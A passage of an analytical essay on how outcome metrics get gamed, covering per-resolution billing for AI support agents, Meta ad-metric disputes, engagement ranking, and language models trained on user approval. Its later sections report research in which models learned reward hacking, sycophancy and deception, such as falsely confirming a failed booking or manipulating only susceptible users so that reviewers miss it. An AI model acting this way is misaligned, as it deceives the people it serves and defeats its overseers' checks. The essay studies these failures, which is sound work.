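Paying for results rather than use benefits the buyer, because the seller has to cover the cost of failed attempts instead of earning money on them. But the seller also earns more whenever a doubtful case counts as a success.

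### One conversation under four definitions

A customer asks a clothing shop's AI agent where her refund for a returned coat is. The agent asks for her order number and postcode, and she gives both. It replies that refunds take up to ten days and links to the returns policy. She has already waited three weeks, so she closes the tab and calls her bank to dispute the payment.

Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, would charge the shop $0.99. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or when she leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an "assumed resolution". According to its help page, a frustrated customer who just leaves counts as one, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person.

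Salesforce announced its Help Agent with the promise that there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". The detailed rule, which Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explained to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, is narrower. A conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and it either ends without a transfer to a person or ends with explicitly positive feedback. If the customer says nothing for two hours in a chat, or ten minutes on the phone, Salesforce bills $2. Salesforce can therefore charge for a conversation with a customer who leaves unhappy without saying so. Asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said that Salesforce can't see why customers leave or what they do next.

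HubSpot waits 72 hours after the customer's last message before counting a conversation as resolved. According to its *Understand the customer agent*, the conversation qualifies if the agent shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, and the customer did not ask for a person or trigger a transfer rule. Sending a link to the returns policy can therefore count as a resolution. According to CRM Curator, a small industry site, HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolved conversation.

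Zendesk also waits 72 hours, but then a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfied the request. Zendesk bills the resolution as "verified" if the model judges that it did, and otherwise labels it "contained" and doesn't bill it. In the coat example, the model could detect that "up to ten days" is no answer if the customer mentioned the three weeks in her message. Otherwise, the transcript looks like a question with a good reply.

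| Seller | She leaves without a word | She complains four days later |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | Intercom deducts the charge if she returns to the same conversation |
| Salesforce | $2 | Definition gives no rule |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | The charge stands, and a new resolution in an email thread adds another |
| Zendesk | Depends on the model's verdict | Definition gives no rule |

Intercom's refund rule is the most generous of these because it applies even after the billing period has ended, but it still requires the customer to return to the same conversation. If she phones the shop instead, the original chat stays marked as resolved. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the company's rules before May 2026, states that visits through different channels, browsers or devices count as separate interactions. The most determined customers, who try chat,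 then email, then the phone, are therefore the hardest to identify as still having the same unsolved problem.

### When a person steps in

Suppose an employee notices the coat conversation and sends the refund. Intercom still charges for a resolution, because Fin had given an answer and the customer had not asked for help. Under HubSpot's similar rule, only a transfer that the customer initiates stops the charge. The charge still applies if a manager reassigns the conversation by hand or, on HubSpot's wording, if the agent shares an article and then transfers the conversation because its confidence is low.

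Intercom also charges $0.99 for some transfers to a person. A transfer is billable if it completes a procedure the buyer has written, and free if Fin makes it under the buyer's general escalation rules. The charge is arguably reasonable, since collecting a customer's details and sending her to the right department is useful work. Intercom justifies the wider definition of an outcome by arguing that success "stopped being binary" as Fin took on harder tasks. But transfers that look the same to the customer can then count as a success or a failure, depending on which settings page holds the buyer's instruction.

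Intercom's help page contradicts itself. Intercom promises there that a conversation is never billable if the customer explicitly asks for a person "at any point". Further down, it describes a setting that makes Fin collect information before the transfer. If a customer asks for a person but gives up when Fin requests her details, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

### Behaviour that each definition would reward

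None of the four companies' billing pages explains whether the company trains its agent on billed outcomes. Suppose a company does train its agent this way, and bills under Intercom's rules, which charge $0.99 for an answer that gets no reply but nothing for a clarifying question that gets no reply. Take an invented example of 100 customers whose question could mean two things. If the agent asks which they mean, perhaps 70 reply and get the right answer, and 30 leave. The company bills $69.30. If the agent guesses, perhaps 50 get the right answer, 30 get a wrong one and leave without replying, and 20 ask for a person. The company bills $79.20 for 80 conversations, although the agent has helped 20 fewer people. Asking and guessing are then a hackable pair of policies in the sense that Skalse and colleagues defined.

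Salesforce requires a minimum of two turns before it bills for a conversation, so it doesn't charge for people who open a chat and leave. But it also earns nothing when the agent solves the problem in its first reply and the customer leaves satisfied. The agent could make that conversation billable by asking for information it doesn't need, such as a postcode, to get another turn.

The 72-hour windows at HubSpot and Zendesk reward agents for delay. "Please allow five working days" is sometimes the correct answer, and it also pushes any complaint past the deadline. Zendesk's language model might flag an agent that overuses the phrase, but it evaluates the text of the conversation, so "I have issued your refund" could pass whether or not any money has moved.

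Fin also works in sales, where more money depends on each decision. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that the prospect does not. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, so when a prospect is vague about their budget, Intercom earns about ten times as much if Fin decides that they qualify.

Under some older rules, an outcome could count without a capable agent. Zendesk could count a resolution when its software sent an automatic reply to a ticket and neither the customer nor the support staff added a reply for 72 hours. A shop with a slow support team could pay for resolutions because its own employees had not yet answered. Zendesk stopped charging for these automatic replies in May 2026.

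The definition of a resolution affects the seller's profit. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom launched Fin at $0.99 per resolution while expecting each one to cost $1.21, and later reached healthy margins. The seller also pays for failed conversations, so its cost per resolution falls as the share of conversations counted as resolved rises. If Fin at first resolved 40 percent of conversations, a cost of $1.21 per resolution is about 48 cents per conversation. At 50 percent, the same cost per conversation is about 97 cents per resolution, which turns the loss into a small profit. That ten-point increase could come from better answers or from a looser definition of a resolution.

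Sellers have reasons not to overcount outcomes. A buyer can read the transcripts, tighten the escalation rules or cancel the contract, and a seller with thousands of buyers has a reputation to lose. These restraints work best on errors that the buyer notices, and the buyer is unlikely to notice an error if its customer leaves without complaining.

### How often a counted resolution is a real one

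Nobody outside the vendors appears to have published a measurement of how often billed resolutions solve the customer's problem. The vendors publish resolution rates, but not how many billed customers contacted the company again about the same problem. Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67 percent across more than 7,000 teams. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70 percent of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. The two companies define resolution differently, so the rates can't show which agent is better, and neither rate measures how many customers got what they came for.

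Changing what a rate counts can move it substantially while the service stays the same. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the company's reported rate, which used to include only verified resolutions, has also included contained ones since 18 May 2026. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 10 involve no real request, 30 go to a person, 20 fail the language model's check and 40 pass it. The old rate is 40 percent, and the new one is 60 percent because it adds the 20 that failed the check. Zendesk disclosed the change, warned customers that their rates might rise, and kept billing only for verified resolutions. It also recalculated up to two years of past results, which keeps the trend consistent but makes last year's results look better than they did when first reported.

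The remaining evidence comes from customers' complaints. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) described checking four weeks of tickets by hand. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40 percent. By bosbeest's reading, Fin had not solved 9 of those 16, which leaves 7 real resolutions, or 17.5 percent of the 40 (the post gives 12.5 percent, an arithmetic slip). Even if the 16 tickets were a random sample of Fin's work, the true share of false resolutions could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The sample was not random, and customers with accurate bills rarely post about them.

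At a product event in May 2025, Intercom told customers that it would not charge for a conversation if an employee replied after Fin. When bosbeest praised this change in the same thread, Intercom's staff answered that the company had misdescribed its billing and that the charge still applied. People made this mistake when describing the metric, and no agent had gamed it.

Zendesk's customers made similar complaints when it introduced this kind of billing. In a May 2024 reply to *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer with 14 support staff wrote that Zendesk had counted about 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, against a monthly allowance of 210. The customer had been running the same bot unchanged for years, considered many of the resolutions false, and expected to pay over $10,000 more a year. Zendesk has since added the language model's assessment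 to more of its products and now gives buyers a table of the tickets it counted.

That table makes it much easier to check a bill, and Salesforce also offers full transcripts when a buyer disputes a charge. Raje said the transcripts are for verifying that Salesforce applied its rules correctly. The case of the woman with the coat would not help a buyer win such a dispute, because Salesforce had applied its rule correctly. The consultant Bill Staikos, quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, thinks the harder problem is who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up, reopens the issue or leaves unhappy.

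Zendesk told customers that a dedicated language model would independently verify every resolution, according to TechRadar. The evaluator may well be separate from the agent, which would make it harder for the agent to influence. But Zendesk runs both and is paid when the evaluator confirms a resolution, so the verification is not independent in the sense an auditor would mean.

### From resolved cases to added revenue

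Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, wants to move beyond charging for completed tasks. He told investors that Salesforce would like to charge a customer $2 when its software has earned that customer $20 or even $40, 机器之心 reports. Salesforce already negotiates some contracts that tie its fee to extra sales or lower costs.

A support transcript contains at least some evidence about whether the agent answered the question, but none about what revenue would have been without the agent. 机器之心 points out that if sales rise by 20 percent in the three months after a company installs an agent, the cause may be a new product, a marketing campaign or the season. For this reason, the payments company Stripe advises sellers to agree on attribution rules in advance. This prevents disputes over the invoice, but the agreed rule can still credit the agent with sales it didn't cause. Advertisers and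 platforms have agreed on such rules for years.

### The Shops ads complaint

Advertising platforms also report the results that persuade customers to keep buying ads. Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleges that one of those reports was wrong. He worked on Shops ads, which lead to product pages inside Facebook and Instagram. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, and he says this was because he had raised concerns about the figures.

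According to PPC Land, he alleged in a complaint to a London employment tribunal that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue when it calculated the ROAS (the revenue credited to an ad divided by its cost) of Shops ads. Meta excluded those amounts for its standard ads, as Google did for its own. According to the complaint, Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that this had inflated the ROAS of Shops ads by 17 to 19 percent.

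Suppose a merchant spends $1,000 on Shops ads and receives $4,000 for the goods, while buyers pay another $720 in shipping and tax. The true ROAS is 4, but the reported figure is 4.72, which is 18 percent too high. If the merchant's standard ads have a ROAS of 4.3, Shops ads appear to perform better even though they perform worse. The complaint alleges that Meta's internal reports contained the same kind of error. They showed 70 to 80 percent of Shops ads beating standard campaigns, against a target of 60 percent, but without the inflation the team had missed that target.

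Purkayastha also alleges that Meta subsidized Shops ads in its auctions, raising their bids by as much as 100 percent so that they appeared more often. If merchants paid less than the raised bids, their higher returns would have been real while the subsidy lasted, but would have been poor evidence that the format worked better.

The Employment Tribunal has not decided whether any of this is true. Purkayastha applied for interim relief, an order that can restore a dismissed employee's job or pay until the full hearing if the claim looks likely to succeed. Judge Adkin dismissed the application on 20 August 2025 in a one-sentence judgment that contains no reasons and no finding about ROAS (*Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others*, 2025). *Ex-Meta Worker Can't Keep Job During Whistleblowing Claim* (Dourou, 2025) also describes a refusal to reinstate him while the claim continued. The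 government's case page lists only that decision (*Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Ltd and Others*, 2025). Meta did not comment to PPC Land, though a barrister represented the company's side at the hearing.

If the allegation about shipping and tax is correct, people at Meta misreported the metric by choosing what to count as revenue. The complaint, as PPC Land describes it, does not allege that any bidding program discovered the error. But a program trained on the inflated figure could later have learned to exploit the error by favouring orders with high shipping costs.

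### Viewing time and Potential Reach

Two older disputes with the same company got further in the US courts. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, disclosed that it had overstated how long people watched video ads. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, instead of the number who started the video. If six people leave after one second and four stay for eleven, they watch for a total of 50 seconds. The average is 5 seconds per person, but Facebook's formula gives 12.5.

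Facebook estimated that the error had inflated average viewing time by 60 to 80 percent. In LLE One v. Facebook, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, advertisers alleged that the true figure was 150 to 900 percent and that Facebook had known about the problem for more than a year before disclosing it. Facebook denied wrongdoing and settled in 2019 for $40 million. It had admitted that the formula was faulty, but the settlement did not resolve whether it had knowingly hidden the fault. The error came from a formula that people wrote, and it made the reported average wrong even without an optimizer exploiting it.

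The other lawsuit, DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, concerns Potential Reach, Meta's estimate for advertisers of how many people an ad could reach. The advertisers allege that Meta presented a count of accounts as a count of people, and that duplicate and fake accounts, which users and scammers created, inflated the count by as much as 400 percent. In March 2024 a federal appeals court allowed advertisers to seek damages together as a class, but told the lower court to reconsider whether they could also seek an order changing Meta's conduct. The Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in January 2025. Neither court decided whether Meta had deceived anyone.

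## Engagement and approval as measures of benefit to users

Platforms report Potential Reach and average viewing time to advertisers. They use different numbers to decide what users see, namely how likely each person is to click on, comment on, share or heart a post. Companies treat these reactions as signs that people benefit from the service. But that benefit is private, and a person may not be able to judge it until much later. Social networks have ranked posts by such signals for years, and companies that make chat assistants now train their assistants on them too.

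### From predicted reactions to one score

When someone opened the For You feed on Twitter (now X) in 2023, the company's software gathered about 1,500 posts and had to put them in order. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain, a neural network predicted how likely this person was to like each post, reply to it, retweet it and so on. The software then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

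$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Posts with higher scores went nearer the top. The probabilities came from data on past behaviour, but people at the company chose the weights, and so decided how much a reply was worth compared with a like.

Twitter's published weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Here is how those three would rank two posts, with invented probabilities:

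| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Score | | 0.245 | 0.715 |

The insult scores almost three times as high because the network predicts more replies to it and the formula counts furious and friendly replies equally. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5. If the other two weights stay the same, the insult still scores higher, at 0.29 to the photo's 0.16. The photo scores higher only if the reply weight is below 1.75.

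JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that X's formula uses predictions about one viewer and doesn't count reactions the post has already received. The formula gives a weight of -234 to the chance that the viewer will report a post, which people misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. If you have a one in a thousand chance of reporting a post, it loses 0.234 points in your feed. Rare actions such as reporting need large weights to affect the ranking at all.

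The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that a doubled score doesn't mean doubled reach. He adds that Twitter had to publish the 2023 weights separately because they weren't in the code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found a similar gap in the company's 2025 release. They traced the feed back through the published code and found 13 points where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. Outsiders could often see that X adjusted a score, but not by how much.

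### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that start conversations between people who know each other. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran the feed, gave the example of a friend asking for advice and promised that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

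Facebook had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained show that employees feared users might eventually leave. According to Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the company measured success with a point system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI:

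| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about what the new ranking rewarded. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed struggled to find an audience for its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his staff felt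 "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are examples of the pattern described earlier, in which people outside a company adapt to its metric.

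Facebook's own research is stronger evidence than the complaints of publishers and political parties, which had reasons to blame the company. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its rivals may prefer to blame an algorithm. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also singled out "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking that favoured posts predicted to draw comments or shares from people further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

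Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the fix to other subjects. By her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to measure whether people were benefiting, and a reduction in MSI was now a reason to reject a fix to the ranking, even though the dispute was about whether MSI measured benefit.

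The change achieved some of its aims. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. According to one internal memo, the extra weight given to comments and reshares more than cancelled out those benefits.

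Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that a Facebook spokesperson denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said some had been growing for decades. The spokesperson also cited research that engaging with friends and family on Facebook was better for well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, a general reply to the newspaper's series, Clegg (2021) accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotations and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits.

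Facebook's researchers had written that the ranking rewarded angry posts and that publishers and political parties had noticed. That claim was narrower than the one the spokesperson denied. Clegg's point about trade-offs is fair, and outsiders saw only the documents that a whistleblower had copied.

Facebook's weighting of emoji reactions is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Nieman Lab (2021) summarized a Washington Post report that Facebook had made an "angry" reaction worth five likes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that "love" was also worth five likes and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. This shows that most of the extra points went to posts people loved, but not which posts gained in politics and news, where researchers saw the harm. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

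Changing one weight in the formula may not help much. Li and Gao argue that the problem is that the formula adds its predictions together, so enough predicted likes and retweets can compensate for a lack of thoughtful replies. They rebuilt Twitter's 2023 algorithm and ran it on simulated users, calibrated with posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to stop unreliable sources from gaining exposure, and sometimes helped them. Holding back any post that was unlikely to draw enough replies and quotations worked better. But Li and Gao count replies as thoughtful because they take effort to write, and effort may not be a reliable sign of thought, since the 16,000 comments under BuzzFeed's post took effort too.

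### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose with the tweets people would have chosen, a comparison that Facebook's memos don't make for its own posts. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order, without being told which was which, and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

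The comparison with the newest tweets matters because an angry feed may only reflect a user's choice to follow angry accounts. The table gives the difference between the ranked and newest tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
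| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. But when the tweets were political, they preferred the newest ones to the ranked ones. Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so the ranking raised the company's metric while selecting political tweets that users wanted less.

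Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings of the tweets' content. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants also answered questions about some twenty tweets, which is not much like scrolling past them. Over the longer term, the ranked feed influences whom people follow and what authors write, so it has already had some effect on the newest tweets. That would make the measured differences too small.

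A later study of 715 X users supports the same conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how researchers asked people about their personal values, then compared their For You feeds with posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts into For You if they conflicted with the user's values. The researchers think people often respond to posts because they disagree with them, and the ranking treats those responses as a sign that they want more.

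Milli and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to rank tweets by what people say they want. They sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, so readers would have seen fewer opposing views. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

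The pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. The problem also looks partly fixable. Many tweets tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more of their own side than before. This tie-break relies on a judgment about what is good for public debate that the users did not make.

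*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gives users finer control by ranking posts according to the weight they assign to each value in a list. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that matched their stated values and differed substantially from engagement feeds. A feed that matches someone's values may still not benefit them. According to Stanford HAI, researchers there built a similar browser extension and warned that it could echo the user's tastes.

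### Ranking by questionnaire

A platform can also ask people about each video as they watch it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou did this on a live short-video service. A small panel below the video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain.

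Hardly anyone answers the questionnaire. The panel appears on only about 0.5 percent of views, because it annoys people, and fewer than 2 percent of those who see it click. A million views therefore yield fewer than 100 answers, but far more data on watching, liking and skipping. The answers would barely affect a single model trained on all this data, so Kuaishou's engineers gave the questionnaire its own small set of parameters, trained those on the answers alone, and used them to nudge the main ranking towards videos that people said satisfied them.

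In a seven-day test of the system on 5.1 percent of traffic in two parts of the service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Satisfaction and engagement improved together, which is good news for a company that fears it must give up one for the other.

The gains are small, though, and the questionnaire was used both to train the system and to evaluate it. It also misses some viewers, because the panel appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who leave in disgust after three seconds never see it. Being satisfied with a video also doesn't mean the evening was well spent. The paper describes the result as "sustained user value", but seven days is a short time, and in some platform experiments the effect has reversed over longer periods.

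### Recommenders that change what people want

All these methods treat a user's preferences as fixed and try to discover them. A recommender can also raise its score by changing them.

A hypothetical user watches 30 percent of the cooking videos she is offered and 10 percent of the political rants. After being offered twenty rants, she acquires a taste for them and watches half. A recommender that maximizes the next view will always offer cooking, and gets 30 views from 100 offers. One that maximizes views over all 100 offers will offer rants instead and get 42 views, 2 from the first twenty offers and 40 from the other eighty. The views are real, and by the end she wants the rants, so she would say she was satisfied if surveyed then.

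Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the incentive for recommenders to change users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The incentive arises when designers train a recommender to maximize engagement over a long period, as reinforcement learning allows, because changing users' preferences now can increase engagement later. The recommender can learn to do this without any concept of manipulation, because training reinforces whatever sequence of recommendations led to the most engagement.

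The researchers proposed using a model trained on past data to predict, before release, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. Designers would compare the predicted change with one they consider acceptable, such as how preferences would drift if the system didn't interfere, and penalize the recommender for straying too far from it. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement, but the simulated users' preferences followed rules that the researchers had written. With real people, someone also has to decide which changes are acceptable, because some can be good, such as when a feed gets a teenager interested in chemistry.

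Evidence from live systems is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked feeds and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps up to three months later. Those experiments could not detect the slower effect of a ranking changing what everybody posts, which the Polish party described. Studies of YouTube also found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links rather than recommendations.

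Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on several current issues. Those who switched the other way did not become less conservative, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was off. Neither switch measurably changed people's party loyalty or their hostility to the other side.

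A live feed can change what people follow and believe, and the change can outlast the feed. But nobody seems to have shown publicly that a deployed recommender learned to shift preferences because shifting them raised its score, which is the incentive Carroll and colleagues described. To find out, a researcher would need the platform's training records as well as its users' opinions.

### Love reactions at Meta

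A chat assistant writes its own text, so it can adjust every word to get approval, whereas a feed can only select from posts that people have already written.

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1 percent of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because it correlated with users coming back. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. This correlation may arise because people who like a chatbot both give hearts and come back.

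Han and colleagues trained a model on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to get hearts, and its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts. They then used the prediction as a reward. Three versions of the chatbot had the same training for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

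| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version overused lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes ended conversations that had barely begun. It repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, even though confused users often need such questions.

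The predictor had learned a real pattern, and hearts did increase, but they were no longer linked to satisfaction. In ordinary conversation a goodbye follows a good exchange, and training taught the chatbot to say goodbye without having a good exchange first. Laidlaw and colleagues define this pattern as reward hacking.

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both trained versions. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, and the predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. The paper's introduction reports up to 28 percent more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that got 28 percent lost 16 percent of its helpfulness score. The milder version is easier to defend, but its 9.7 percent gain is less certain than it looks. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned users, not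 individual prompts, to each version, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. On the paper's own figures, the gain could be below 1 percent, and the true margin of error is probably wider.

Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights and inspecting the results. They suggest rewarding hearts in future systems only when a reply already scores high on helpfulness, so that a goodbye counts only where someone might want one. People noticed the goodbyes because they were silly, but a chatbot that had learned to agree with its users slightly more often would have been harder to catch by reading samples.

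### OpenAI withdraws an update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

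The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believed that this reward and other changes, including changes to the model's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment, did not publish an experiment that separated the effects, and did not claim that the ratings alone caused the problem.

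The update did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the evaluations and the live test. The live test was little help because it measured approval, which the new reward had encouraged.

### Users who are easiest to please

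OpenAI's model flattered so many people that users complained within days. A model that misbehaved with only a few users might go undetected for much longer, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training could produce one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models on the approval of simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, a model might tell a user that a failed booking had gone through, because a user who believes that gives a good rating.

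The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users responsive to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Targeting these users earns more reward than manipulating everyone. If flattery wins approval from 2 users in 100 and annoys the other 98, a model that flatters only those 2 can win approval from all 100. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

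Williams and colleagues also tested two remedies, mixing in ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations before training. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

Because language models played the users, the study shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens in products. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) later tested the assumption that real people reward this behaviour, by having people discuss personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers better and were more willing to use the model again.

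In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They searched for conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or drafting a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but these products are used so widely that this still means a great many people. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the advice or adopted the assistant's judgment of another person. Users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversations favorably, so even feedback given in hindsight will miss the harm if the user never discovers it.

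## Sales and persuasion as rewards for language models

Rewarding an agent for sales can reward it for false promises, even though a payment looks like firmer evidence than a heart or a thumbs-up. When the chain of dental clinics bought its 12,000-dollar subscription, the vendor could confirm the order and the payment in seconds. But if the sales agent had falsely promised that the software would import the clinics' old X-rays, the payment and the agent's reward would have been the same.

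Better attribution would not detect this. If the clinics bought the software only because of the false promise, the agent did cause the sale, and the $12,000 is incremental revenue.

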